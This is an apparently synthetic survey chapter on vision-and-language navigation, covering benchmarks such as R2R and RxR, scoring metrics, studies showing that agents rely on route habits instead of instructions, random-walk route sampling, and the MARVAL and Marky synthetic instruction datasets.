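# Large synthetic datasets and targeted grounding methods for navigation agents that ignore their instructions

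## The navigation task and how an agent can succeed without reading

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), an agent moves through a building by following a written instruction and using what it sees. An instruction might be to leave a bedroom, go left along a hallway and stop at a sofa. The model that reads the instruction and chooses the movements is called the navigator. Most of the research uses simulators built from scans of real homes and offices, and the long-term aim is to build robots that people can direct in ordinary language.

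A navigation agent can stop in the right place, such as beside a sofa, without using its instructions. Benchmark routes have regular shapes and many junctions leave little choice, so a trained agent can reach a fair number of goals by repeating patterns from training. From 2022 onwards, researchers raised success rates with millions of machine-written instructions. Success rates alone cannot show whether this volume of data also makes agents' actions depend on what the instructions say, so that claim needs separate evidence.

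### One episode, from start to stop

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard form of the task with the Room-to-Room benchmark (R2R). Its scenes come from Matterport3D, a collection of 10,800 panoramic photographs of 90 buildings. The panoramas are about 2.25 metres apart, and R2R treats each as a viewpoint on a graph, with a line between two viewpoints wherever a robot could pass. A building has 117 viewpoints on average, each with about four neighbours.

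At the start of an episode, the agent receives the whole instruction, a starting viewpoint and heading, and the first image. At each step it can turn its camera or move to a neighbouring viewpoint, and the simulator shows the new view. The episode ends when the agent selects the stop action. The agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal, and fails if it walks past the goal and keeps going.

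To make the routes, Anderson and colleagues sampled a start and a goal, mostly in different rooms, and took the shortest path between them. They kept only paths that were at least 5 metres long and had four to six steps. Crowd workers then wrote 21,567 instructions, about three for each of the 7,189 routes, with an average length of 29 words. The workers knew that a follower only had to reach the goal, and the benchmark likewise scored where the agent stopped and ignored the path it took.

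The graph makes the task easier than it would be for a real robot. In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) listed what it provides: the layout of passable connections, flawless movement between points several metres apart, and the agent's exact position. They moved the R2R routes into 3D reconstructions of the same buildings, where the agent sees through one forward-facing camera and can get stuck on furniture. It has four actions: move forward 0.25 metres, turn left 15 degrees, turn right 15 degrees, and stop. An average route takes about 56 actions. Only 77% of the R2R routes could be converted, because the reconstructions have holes and moved chairs. The best agent of the time reached the goal in roughly a third of episodes in new buildings. This version is now called R2R-CE, for continuous environments.

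The other main benchmark is Room-across-Room (RxR), which Ku, Anderson and colleagues designed partly to correct biases in R2R (*Room-Across-Room*, 2020). It has 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu for 16,500 routes. The instructions average 78 words. The routes average 14.9 metres, compared with 9.4 metres in R2R, and 44.5% of them are not the shortest way to the goal. RxR-CE is the continuous version. *Uni-NaVid* (2024), which presents a video-based model trained to output movements, uses the same 3-metre rule and a limit of 500 steps for both continuous benchmarks.

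All of these benchmarks divide their test routes by building. In R2R, the training data comes from 61 buildings, and the seen validation split has another 1,020 instructions from those same buildings. The unseen validation split uses 11 other buildings, and the final test uses 18 more. "Unseen" refers only to the buildings. The routes inside them come from the same sampling procedure as the training routes, so they have the same typical lengths and shapes.

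### Scoring the path

Three scores recur throughout the literature. The success rate (SR) over N episodes is the share that end near the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still gives it in the original form, with a threshold that is typically 3 metres:

$$SR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad S_i = 1 \text{ if the agent stops within the threshold, otherwise } 0.$$

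Success weighted by path length (SPL), which *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) proposed as the primary measure for navigation, lowers the credit for a roundabout success. With ℓ for the shortest distance from start to goal and p for the distance the agent actually covered:

$$SPL = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \cdot \frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ \ell_i)}.$$

Normalized dynamic time warping (nDTW) compares the agent's whole path Q with the described path R. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, adapted it from a technique for aligning time series. The calculation pairs the points of the two paths in order, start with start and end with end, and finds the pairing with the smallest total distance, DTW(R,Q). It then scales that total by the number of points in R and the success threshold:

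$$nDTW(R,Q) = \exp\left(-\frac{DTW(R,Q)}{|R| \cdot d_{th}}\right).$$

An agent that ignores its instruction can get a higher SPL, but a lower nDTW, than one that follows it. In a simple example, four viewpoints A, B, C and D lie at the corners of a square with 4-metre sides, and an agent can walk along any side. The agent starts at A, the goal is D, and the instruction describes the long way round through B and C, 12 metres in total. An agent that walks directly from A to D succeeds, and its SPL is 4/4 = 1. The best pairing of its path with the described route matches B with A and C with D, at 4 metres each, so the agent's nDTW is exp(−8/(4 × 3)), or about 0.51. An agent that walks the described route also succeeds, with an nDTW of 1 and an SPL of 4/12, or about 0.33.

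On R2R this conflict hardly arises, because the described route is already the shortest one. It appears on R4R, a variant that joins pairs of R2R routes and their instructions end to end (*Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, 2021). Ilharco and colleagues trained one agent on R4R with rewards for approaching the goal and another with rewards for matching the described path. Their success rates in unseen buildings were 28.7% and 28.5%, but their nDTW scores were 26.9% and 30.4%. The survey *Vision-Language Navigation* (2021) similarly criticized SPL because an agent can score well by finding the correct target without following the instruction.

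nDTW is the better measure of adherence, but it too is silent about causes. If habit happens to lead an agent along the described route, its nDTW is perfect, and the instruction could have been blank.

### Three shortcuts

The simplest shortcut is to remember the training buildings. With only 61 of them to learn from, an agent can learn to associate a particular staircase or carpet with the direction routes usually take from there. Anderson and colleagues saw signs of this. Success in new buildings levelled off early in training while success in the training buildings kept rising, and their best training method ended at 38.6% success on the seen split and 21.8% on the unseen one.

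An exploration prior is more general. It is a learned habit about where routes usually go and stop. Agents can learn one from R2R because its routes are direct and nearly uniform in length, a result of how its makers sampled them. Ku and colleagues measured how well such a habit can perform by testing a rule that involves no learning. The rule is to take the correct first step, then go straight ahead and stop after the average number of steps. It succeeds on 27.2% of R2R routes in unseen buildings, and on 13.7% of RxR routes. These figures overstate what an agent can achieve without reading, since the first step is taken from the reference route. With a random initial heading, the same rule succeeds on 8.2% and 8.0% of routes, respectively. The correct first step, which an agent might get from a single word of the instruction, therefore adds 19 percentage points on R2R.

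An agent can also obey direction words, such as "left", "right" and "stop", while ignoring landmarks. In *Are You Looking?*, Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) gave the example of an instruction to turn left at the couch. If the graph offers only one left turn, the agent doesn't need to see the couch. This agent does read part of the instruction, but it will go wrong where there are two left turns and the couch marks the correct one.

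Memory of a training building cannot help an agent in a new one. Habits about route shape still work in any building whose routes were chosen by the same rules, and "left" means the same thing everywhere. A good score on the unseen split therefore rules out memory of the building, but not the other two explanations.

### Taking an input away

The first systematic check was to retrain agents with part of their input missing. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) replaced the original R2R agent's language input, image input or both with zeros, in training as well as testing. An agent with neither still received its previous action and the available moves. The researchers trained each version with two methods. In teacher forcing, the agent always follows the correct route. In student forcing, it follows its own choices and learns from the correction, so it sees more of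 each building.

| Success on R2R (%) | Teacher forcing, seen | Teacher forcing, unseen | Student forcing, seen | Student forcing, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 27.1 | 19.6 | 38.6 | 21.8 |
| No language | 21.2 | 16.6 | 30.6 | 13.3 |
| No vision | 23.0 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| Previous actions only | 18.5 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Random heading, then forward | 15.9 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

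These numbers show two shortcuts. Under student forcing, the agent without language reached 30.6% success in familiar buildings, about four fifths of the full agent's rate. In new buildings it fell to 13.3%, below the random baseline, as expected if it had memorized the familiar ones. Under teacher forcing, the agent given only its previous actions and the available moves reached 17.1% in new buildings, within 2.5 points of the full agent. Thomason and colleagues traced this to regularities in the training routes, from which an agent can learn never to turn left immediately after turning right, or to go forward an average number of times.

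Each row describes a separately trained agent, so the table shows how well an agent can do on the dataset without language, but not how much the full agent relied on language.

Hu and colleagues repeated half of this test in 2019 on two stronger agents. They removed vision but never language, so their results are evidence about whether agents use landmarks, not about whether they read at all. In unseen buildings, Speaker-Follower succeeded 35.2% of the time without images and 29.0% with them under teacher forcing. Self-Monitoring's best success rates there were 39.7% without images and 40.5% with them. Images did help in the training buildings, where they raised Speaker-Follower's success rate from 29.7% to 53.3% under student forcing. The agents had learned the look of particular rooms, but it was the match between words and the geometry of the graph that carried over to new buildings, which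 fits fairly well with the agents following direction words.

Ku and colleagues designed RxR's routes to vary widely in length, approach their goals indirectly, remain natural to describe and cover each building evenly. On these routes, an agent without language succeeded 7.8% of the time in unseen buildings, no better than a random walk at 8.8%. The agent without vision reached 16% to 18%, depending on the language of the instructions, and the agent with both reached about 22% to 23%. The better routes made the exploration prior nearly useless, at least for this type of agent, but the blind agent's score shows that following direction words still helped.

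### Changing the input of a trained agent

From 2021, researchers also tested agents by altering their input only after training. In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) tested four R2R agents with original success rates between 49.8% and 63.9% in unseen buildings. In one test, they blanked every noun in the instruction. In another, they left the instruction intact but painted over the objects it mentioned in the images, filling each region with the average colour around it. As controls, they blanked the same number of random words or painted over the same number of random objects.

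Painting over the objects mentioned in the instructions had little effect. Every agent still succeeded more than 44% of the time. Success rates fell by 5% to 24% of their original values, only 2 to 5 points more than when random objects were painted over. Blanking the nouns reduced success more, by 20% to 38%. If the agents had been matching the word "sink" to the sink in view, removing either one should have done similar damage. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the alignment between words and objects was doubtful.

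The nouns still matter, however. Blanking them reduced performance by 5 to 13 points more than blanking random words did. A likely explanation is that the agent gets information about the shape of the route from nouns such as "hallway" and "stairs", which it can use without picking out any one object. Painting over a sink also leaves the rest of the kitchen visible. Direction words mattered as well. They make up about 7% of the words in an R2R instruction, compared with 20% for nouns, and blanking them reduced performance by 11% to 23%, compared with 3% to 12% for the control.

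These tests score whole episodes, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, tested single decisions instead. The people who recorded the RxR instructions spoke as they moved, so the dataset links words to places. This let Yang and colleagues cut an instruction off at any viewpoint. They forced an agent along the route to that point, appended a short command such as "turn left and go forward", and compared the probabilities of its next moves with and without the command. For the direction tests, they used only places with at least one neighbour in the commanded direction and at least two elsewhere, so the agent could obey but also had other moves available. This is an instruction intervention, in which the experimenter changes only the text and records how the agent's actions change.

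HAMT, the agent studied most closely, was then near the state of the art. It responded strongly to direction words. A command to go left raised the probability of a leftward move by 0.38, and a command to go right raised the probability of a rightward move by 0.44. It also stopped when told to. However, it always assigned some probability to going forward, the most common movement in the training routes. It responded much less to object names. "Walk towards the chair", and similar commands for objects within 3 metres, raised the probability of heading that way by only 0.069. The same commands cut the chance of stopping from 65% to 37%, so HAMT was evidently responding to the instruction to walk, but much less to the object that specified where.

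"Ignores language" is therefore too coarse a description of these agents, and it is more useful to ask which words change which actions. HAMT reliably used direction words but hardly used object words, and the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested used nouns in some way that did not depend on seeing the objects.

Yang and colleagues also compared HAMT with EnvDrop, an older, weaker agent, by the average probability that each placed on moves matching the command. HAMT scored 43.7 for turns, compared with EnvDrop's 27.1, but only 12.0 for objects, compared with 11.1. An agent can evidently become much better at the benchmark while its use of landmarks barely changes. This is the best early reason to doubt that a rising success rate means better reading in general.

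### More data or better grounding

Researchers have proposed two answers. The first is to train the navigator on more data, using an instruction generator (called a speaker in older papers) to write instructions for routes that have none. The reasoning is that a habit that works in 61 buildings will work less well across hundreds, and that with enough varied examples the instruction becomes the only reliable guide. The second is a targeted grounding remedy, which changes the data, the training loss or the output format so that the agent has to use the instruction. Grounding here means the link between words and the things, places and movements they refer to.

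Ku and colleagues tried small versions of both approaches in 2020, and neither clearly helped. They doubled the training pairs from 252,000 to 504,000 by machine-translating every instruction into the other two languages, and success fell in all three, in Hindi from 23.0% to 18.7%. They suspected that translations of the same routes added little new. They also trained the agent's visual attention on what the human annotators had looked at, which left success about the same or slightly lower and nDTW the same or slightly higher. These early trials used one small agent and don't show whether later methods work, but they do show that the number of pairs is a poor guide to how much new information the agent receives. The same caution applies to generated instructions. The 2021 survey reported a study in which only a small portion of the instructions in one widely used synthetic set closely matched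 their routes.

Benchmark scores cannot show which of the two answers is right. More data can raise SR by improving exploration, recognition of doorways, or recovery from mistakes, without changing how the agent uses words. A grounding remedy can also raise SR for incidental reasons, such as adding training examples. Deciding between the answers requires an instruction intervention at a route fork, a point where two or more onward routes are possible and only the instruction determines which to take.

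Suppose the fork has branches a and b, and two instructions differ only in the words that pick out the branch. The building, the history and the view stay the same. The agent's sensitivity is then

$$\Delta = P(a \mid \text{instruction for } a) - P(a \mid \text{instruction for } b).$$

An agent that does not use those words has Δ = 0, however strong its habits, and one that always follows them has Δ = 1. The test asks for both branches because a habit can satisfy one instruction of the pair but never both. This is also better than comparing against no command, where part of the effect may come from the agent learning that it should move instead of stop. The pairs need to include forks where only a landmark distinguishes the branches, since HAMT would do well on a test that used only left and right turns.

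The measurement must then be repeated at several data sizes, with the same navigator and the same forks, once with the grounding remedy and once without. If Δ for landmarks rises steadily with more data and reaches the level of the remedied agent, scale is enough. If SR rises while Δ stays flat, the extra data have taught the agent to get around buildings. A remedy is worthwhile if it raises Δ at a fixed data size, and more so if the advantage persists at the largest size. The comparison between EnvDrop and HAMT cannot isolate the effect of data because the two agents differ in architecture and training tasks. NavBind and other tests were first applied to large navigators in 2026, after most of the big synthetic datasets had appeared.

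## Changing how training routes are sampled: Take the Scenic Route (2020)

A navigator learns its habits from its training routes, so one way to weaken those habits is to choose the routes differently. Yu, Deng and colleagues tried this on R2R in *Take the Scenic Route* (2020). They started from Speaker-Follower, a 2018 system that pairs a navigator with an instruction generator. The generator wrote instructions for new routes in the training buildings. This extra data raised the navigator's success rate from 52.1% to 66.4% on the seen split but only from 31.2% to 35.5% on the unseen split, so the gap between them grew from 21 points to 31.

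Yu and colleagues thought the routes were partly responsible. R2R and the Speaker-Follower data both consist of shortest paths, which use some exits from a viewpoint far more often than others. From the end of a hallway, for example, nearly all shortest paths go back down the hallway and few enter the closet. Yu and colleagues call an agent's preference for a viewpoint's most common exit an action prior, which is a form of the building memory described earlier.

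*Take the Scenic Route* measured this by counting how often the Speaker-Follower routes went from each viewpoint to each of its neighbours and turning the counts into probabilities. It then tested a greedy agent that had only these probabilities, with no instruction or images. The agent took the most probable exit five times and stopped. On the seen split it succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 12% for an agent taking five random steps and 66% for the full Speaker-Follower navigator. The greedy agent had the advantage of always knowing its exact viewpoint, which a real navigator has to work out from images. Like the earlier tests of agents without language, this test does not show how much the full navigator relied on habit.

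### Random walks instead of shortest paths

Yu and colleagues replaced the extra shortest paths with random walks, which they produced in five steps:

1. Choose a starting viewpoint from the training buildings, with all viewpoints equally likely.
2. Draw a route length from the lengths in the R2R training set.
3. Move to random neighbours until the route has that length, never returning to a viewpoint already on it.
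4. If the route ends within 3 metres of its start, discard it and draw another.
5. Have the instruction generator write an instruction for the finished route.

They checked the result with a skew factor. For a viewpoint i with d exits, where P(j | i) is the share of departing routes that go to neighbour j, it is

$$\text{skew}_i = d \cdot \max_j P(j \mid i).$$

A skew factor of 1 means that routes use every exit from a viewpoint equally. Many viewpoints in R2R and the Speaker-Follower data had high skew factors, but with random walks, 96% of viewpoints were close to 1.

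The generator learned from R2R's human-written instructions and did not change afterwards. The navigator trained for 40,000 iterations on the generated data, then for 20,000 on the original R2R data. Random walks also restricted the training method. Student forcing requires a correct next move after every mistake the agent makes. With shortest paths, the trainer can recompute the way to the goal. A random walk has no such correction, so Yu and colleagues used teacher forcing, which keeps the agent on the given route. Their own implementation produced these results:

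| Extra routes | Training method | SR seen (%) | SR unseen (%) | Gap (points) | SPL unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Student forcing | 57.1 | 27.2 | 29.9 | 18.7 |
| Shortest paths | Student forcing | 61.6 | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.1 |
| None | Teacher forcing | 51.6 | 32.5 | 19.1 | 29.0 |
| Shortest paths | Teacher forcing | 54.0 | 33.8 | 20.2 | 31.0 |
| Random walks | Teacher forcing | 53.0 | 38.9 | 14.1 | 36.0 |

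The fall in the gap from 31.9 points to 14.1, which Yu and colleagues emphasize, reflects changes to both the routes and the training method. Switching to teacher forcing accounts for 11.7 points of the fall, and random walks for the other 6.1. It is fairer to compare only the three agents trained with teacher forcing. Among these, adding shortest paths raised success in unseen buildings by 1.3 points, and adding random walks raised it by 6.4. The agent trained on random walks also took routes about as direct as the shortest-path agent's, judging by how close each agent's SPL is to its success rate, perhaps because its training ended on R2R's direct routes.

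This is good evidence that the choice of routes matters, but weaker evidence that the agent relied more on its instructions. Yu and colleagues argue that it does so without action priors, but they did not test this by altering the instructions. Random walks might also have helped by showing the agent more of each building. The agent received new walks throughout training, for a total of about 2.6 million examples (40,000 batches of 64). *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) puts the Speaker-Follower data at about 170,000 pairs. If the shortest-path agent trained on that fixed set, it saw each pair about 15 times. The random-walk agent may therefore have benefited from more varied data as well as from balanced exits.

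The method also does not prevent an agent from learning to stop after about five steps, because the walks have the same lengths as R2R routes.

### Other explanations and other routes

The gap in success rates between seen and unseen buildings also has a visual explanation. In *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020) kept the R2R routes and changed the agent's visual features. With ordinary image features, which carry details of texture and style, their agent succeeded 56.1% of the time in seen buildings and 47.5% in unseen ones. When they replaced these features with estimates of how much of each view belonged to categories such as walls and doors, the gap disappeared, with success rates of 52.6% in seen buildings and 53.3% in unseen ones.

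Zhang and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to visual appearance and that the navigation graph was not a major cause. As evidence about the graph, they trained an agent without images, which scored 38.5% in seen buildings and 41.0% in unseen ones. However, an agent without images can't recognize where it is, so it couldn't have used an action prior for a particular viewpoint. Overfitting to appearance is compatible with learning such priors, because a prior of this kind needs both a recognizable place and an exit that training routes usually take from it. Yu and colleagues reduced the bias toward particular exits by sampling routes that use them more evenly, while Zhang and colleagues made the places harder to recognize.

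Another experiment fits this reading. Zhang and colleagues divided the training buildings by floor and trained an agent on one set of floors. It succeeded on 62.5% of test routes that crossed its training routes, 47.8% of routes elsewhere in the same buildings, and 42.4% of routes in new buildings.

*Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation* argues the opposite, that agents should exploit the preference for shortest paths. People giving directions usually choose an efficient route, so the preference is part of the task as well as the dataset. Even RxR routes, many of which are indirect, consist of a few shortest paths joined together, with about 0.25 shortest paths per step, compared with about 0.79 for random routes in the same buildings. Random walks are therefore a poor model of the routes people will ask a robot to follow.

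That objection does not rule them out as training data, but it does show that an agent can have a prior and still need to read the instruction. An agent that has a map and assumes a shortest path must still choose among about 117 possible destinations in an average building, and only the instruction identifies the right one. Habits are harmful when they determine that choice before the agent reads the instruction.

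Ku and colleagues sampled indirect routes for RxR without using random walks. They chose a sequence of up to five rooms with no repeats, then took the shortest path through that sequence. People wrote the instructions, and human followers reached the goal 93.9% of the time. For synthetic data, *Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation via Adversarial Path Sampling* (2019) instead chose routes that were difficult for the current navigator.

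### A fork with three exits

Suppose an agent often comes to forks where it can go straight, left or right, and nothing in view shows which way the route goes. If 70% of routes in the training data go straight, 20% go left and 10% go right (invented numbers), the skew factor is 2.1.

The training loss at a fork is −ln p, where p is the probability that the agent gave to the correct exit. The unit is the nat. An agent that never reads does best by matching its probabilities to the shares in the data, and its average loss is then

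$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}.$$

If the three exits were equally common, its loss would be ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. An agent that reads correct instructions perfectly has a loss of zero in both cases, so reading lowers the loss by 0.80 nats per decision with the uneven routes and 1.10 with the balanced ones. Always taking the most common exit gets five out of five such forks right 17% of the time with the uneven routes, compared with 0.4% when the exits are equally common.

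In general, with a for the action, v for the view and ℓ for the instruction, the saving is the mutual information between action and instruction once the view is known:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v,\ell).$$

H(a | v) is the uncertainty about the action after seeing the view, and H(a | v, ℓ) is the uncertainty that remains after also reading the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) uses the same quantity to separate the information about an action that is in the view from the information that only the instruction adds. *CAST* (2025) likewise predicts that a model will attend to language when the language adds information that the observation lacks.

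The table adds a fork that the agent recognizes from training, where 95% of routes took the same exit. It also shows how much reading the instruction helps when 3 in 10 instructions name a wrong exit, with the two wrong exits equally likely.

| Shares of the three exits (invented) | Saving from correct instructions (nats) | Saving when 3 in 10 are wrong (nats) | Five forks right by habit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
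| 95/4/1, at a familiar fork | 0.22 | 0.04 | 77 |
| 70/20/10, at forks in general | 0.80 | 0.19 | 17 |
| Equal | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.4 |

Adding buildings moves the agent from the first row towards the second, because it can no longer remember every fork and has to rely on the general pattern. But that pattern stays at 70/20/10 if the new routes follow the same sampling rule. Only a different rule can move the agent to the third row, so the sampling rules of the large synthetic datasets MARVAL (2022) and ScaleVLN (2023) matter as well as their size. A saving of 0.80 nats is still a strong incentive to read the instructions, so the example does not predict that an agent trained on uneven routes will ignore them.

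Wrong instructions reduce the saving in every row, and with uneven routes they can make it correct to disobey. Suppose the instruction is to turn right. The probability that the true exit is right and the instruction is accurate is 0.10 × 0.70, or 0.07. The probability that the true exit is straight on but the instruction is to turn right is 0.70 × 0.15, or 0.105, so the agent does better by going straight on. With balanced exits, it would do better to follow the instruction.

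Generators of the time made many errors. Zhao and colleagues found that people following instructions from Speaker-Follower's generator reached the goal 42.3% of the time in seen buildings and 35.8% in unseen ones. With human-written instructions in the seen buildings, people succeeded 75.1% of the time, and even when the researchers randomly swapped the nouns in those instructions, they succeeded 51.3% of the time. A failed route doesn't show how many forks the instruction got wrong, so these figures can't be compared directly with those in the table. All the tests also used R2R's shortest paths, the kind of route the generator was trained on.

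Yu and colleagues used the same type of generator on random walks, which probably made its instructions worse, though they did not measure this. Balancing the exits may have made reading the instructions more useful, but the less accurate text may have made it less so.

### Evidence from robot arms

Experiments with robot arms support the idea that agents need language when they can't tell the task from what they see. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a vision-language-action model (VLA), a pretrained vision-language model that has learned to output movements. They trained one version without instructions on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. In three groups of tasks, each scene had only one task, and this version succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time, compared with 92.0% to 98.8% for the model with instructions. In the fourth group, the same scene could have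 several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, and the version without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the model with instructions.

Lian and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the saving can't exceed H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction once the view is known. *APT* (2026) makes a similar argument and notes that many video frames in robot datasets share a single instruction. If a visible drawer almost always means that the task is to open or close it, an instruction adds little. Navigation differs because many routes can start from the same viewpoint and the view does not reveal the instruction. In the fork example, H(a | v) limits the saving because the routes use the exits unevenly.

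In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined whether more data removes such shortcuts. They studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many separate datasets. Of its 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one dataset. Each dataset has its own rooms and camera angles, so a model can often infer the task from the background.

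Their mathematical analysis takes two equally large datasets with no tasks or camera angles in common. Within each dataset, task u and angle v are independent. Their measure of the shortcut is

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of angles within each dataset, in bits. With one task and one angle per dataset, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With two equally common tasks and two equally common angles in each, C is 4 and the measure falls to 0.5. However, I(u,v) itself remains exactly 1 bit, because the camera angle still reveals which dataset an episode came from. Variety inside separate datasets makes the shortcut a smaller part of the whole but does not remove it.

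Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound for overlapping datasets, which falls to zero when the datasets share all their tasks and angles. That bound is wrong as stated. Suppose two datasets contain the same two tasks and two angles, but the tasks and the angles are each split 90 to 10 in one dataset and 10 to 90 in the other. The measure is then about 0.32, although the bound is zero. Sharing all tasks does not bring the measure to zero if their frequencies differ, and the same applies to buildings that share the same kinds of exits.

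Their experiments do not depend on this bound. In one, they increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle. When they tested a small VLA on new combinations of task and angle, its success rate fell to zero. In another, they trained a real robot arm on two objects, each filmed from a different angle, and then asked it for each object from the other angle. It succeeded 20% of the time. After they added examples of a third object filmed from both angles, it succeeded 75% of the time. These were small tests, with 20 demonstrations per object and about 10 trials per condition, but they show that a few well-chosen examples can stop a model from relying on a shortcut when greater variety does not.

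This supports the argument about building memory if we treat each building as a dataset, its appearance as a camera angle, and its usual exit as a task. It does not extend to the general habit. If every building had the same 70/20/10 split among exits, a building's appearance would not help predict the correct exit, and the measure that Xing and colleagues use would be zero. An agent that never read its instructions would still have a loss of only 0.80 nats.

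## Better synthetic instructions at scale: MARVAL (2022 to 2023)

A navigator gains less from reading its instructions when many of them are wrong, as in the fork example, so the accuracy of synthetic text may matter as much as its volume. Kamath, Anderson and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test of better text in *A New Path*. They trained a navigator called MARVAL (Maximum Augmentation Regime for Vision And Language navigation) on 4.2 million pairs, each made up of a route and a generated instruction.

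In slides for CVPR 2023, Kamath and colleagues gave three possible reasons why synthetic data had brought little progress since Speaker-Follower in 2018. The generated instructions were poor, they covered only the Matterport3D buildings, and the usual training by reinforcement learning made it hard to use more data. Pretraining on captioned photographs from the web had helped only a little. Captions rarely contain phrases such as "do not enter the room in front" or "walk until you see an entrance on your left".

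### The Marky generator

The better instructions came from Marky, a generator that Wang, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) built in *Less is More* to describe landmarks more reliably. Older generators received the whole panorama at every viewpoint and had to select the few objects to mention. The people who recorded RxR's instructions looked at less than 30% of their surroundings and mentioned only some of what they saw. The older generators learned false associations from such examples and often described objects that were not there.

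Marky splits the job in two. A detector first picks out landmarks along the route, and a language model then writes the instruction around them. No navigation dataset had marked landmarks, so Wang and colleagues derived them from the RxR recordings. They extracted 971,000 landmark phrases from 102,000 instructions and scored each phrase i against each frame j of the video of what the speaker saw:

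$$A_{ij} = X(t_i)\cdot Y(r_j) - \big(T(t_i)-T(r_j)\big)^2.$$

The first term is the similarity between the phrase and the frame, computed with MURAL, a model trained on 1.8 billion image-text pairs. The second lowers the score of frames that are far in time from when the speaker said the phrase. In a hand check of 100 instructions, 56.5% of the matches were correct. The figure was 49.6% without the timing term and 23.4% with the timing term alone. A later step searched for a better-centred view of each landmark.

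The language model receives a template with images in the gaps, something like "ahead is [image], go hard left, slight right is [image]". It writes the finished instruction in English, Hindi or Telugu.

Wang and colleagues then asked people to follow the instructions in unseen buildings. On R2R routes, people reached the goal 70.8% of the time with Marky's instructions and 74.9% with human ones. With Speaker-Follower's generator the figure was 42.0%, a little better than in the earlier test by Zhao and colleagues. It rose to 57.8% when Wang and colleagues retrained that older type of generator on RxR, so a good part of Marky's advantage came from richer training data. Marky fell further behind human instructions on RxR's longer and less direct routes, where people succeeded 61.5% of the time with Marky and 78.4% with human instructions.

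The remaining errors are mostly about landmarks. Wang and colleagues examined 110 English instructions for RxR routes and judged 16% of them free of weaknesses. Of the errors they found, 62.9% were flawed descriptions, such as a blue towel described as a napkin, and 11.4% were landmarks that did not exist. Wrong actions, such as "left" for "right", made up only 7.1%. Marky also doesn't account for alternatives to the route, so it can write "leave the room" for a room with several exits without specifying which one to take.

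### From building scans to 4.2 million pairs

About 1.0 million of the Marky instructions describe 330,000 routes in the 61 Matterport3D training buildings. The other 3.2 million describe routes in 491 buildings from Gibson, a collection of 572 scanned indoor spaces. Gibson had panoramas but no navigation graphs, and was too large for people to check graphs by eye.

Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an image model on the Matterport3D graphs to predict where a panorama has a passable neighbour. They linked two Gibson viewpoints i and j if three conditions held:

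$$\lambda_d\frac{g_{ij}}{s_{ij}}-\lambda_p\,p_{ij}\le 1,\qquad s_{ij}\le 3.5\text{ m},\qquad |z_i-z_j|\le 3\text{ m}.$$

Here g is the walking distance around obstacles, s the straight-line distance, p the predicted probability of a link and z the height. The ratio g/s is close to 1 when nothing stands in the way. The researchers tuned the two weights λ on Matterport3D, then added the links each building needed to connect all its viewpoints.

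In Matterport3D's validation buildings, 69.5% of the links this method predicted were in the existing graphs, and it found 71.3% of the links in those graphs. The Gibson graphs are probably about as inaccurate. When a link is missing at a fork, the agent has fewer exits to choose from, so it needs the instruction less there.

RxR's method of sampling sequences of rooms needs room labels, which Gibson lacks. Kamath and colleagues instead drew three random viewpoints and computed the shortest path that visits all of them. They discarded routes longer than 40 metres or 16 steps and sampled at most 3,000 per building. This gave about 1.06 million routes averaging 19.3 metres, each with an instruction in all three languages.

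The detours in these routes are moderate. If the distances between the three viewpoints are a ≤ b ≤ c, the shortest route through all three has length a + b. It connects the two viewpoints that are farthest apart by way of the third, and is at most twice as long as the direct path between them. Each leg is still a shortest path. Kamath and colleagues did not report how evenly the routes use the exits at a fork.

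| Training set | Who or what wrote the text | Instructions | Average steps | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | People | 14,000 | 5.0 | 26 |
| RxR | People | 79,000 | 8.1 | 78 |
| Speaker-Follower | Older generator | 178,000 | 5.1 | 21 |
| Marky-Matterport | Marky | 1.0 million | 9.5 | 87 |
| Marky-Gibson | Marky | 3.2 million | 7.1 | 71 |

Finally, Kamath and colleagues made 200 visually altered versions of each Matterport3D building, because agents tend to overfit to the exact spots where the scanning camera stood. In each version, every panorama had a 50% chance of moving by up to 1.5 metres, and a generative image model generated the view from the new position.

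### The navigator and its training tasks

MARVAL is a transformer that processes the instruction, the past views and moves, the current panorama and the available moves as one sequence, in which every element can attend to every other. It chooses one move at a time, from about five options on average. Its weights started from random values, but its image features come from MURAL, the model that Marky uses to represent landmarks. Because of this shared representation, MARVAL may learn more easily from Marky's text than from the text of an equally good generator.

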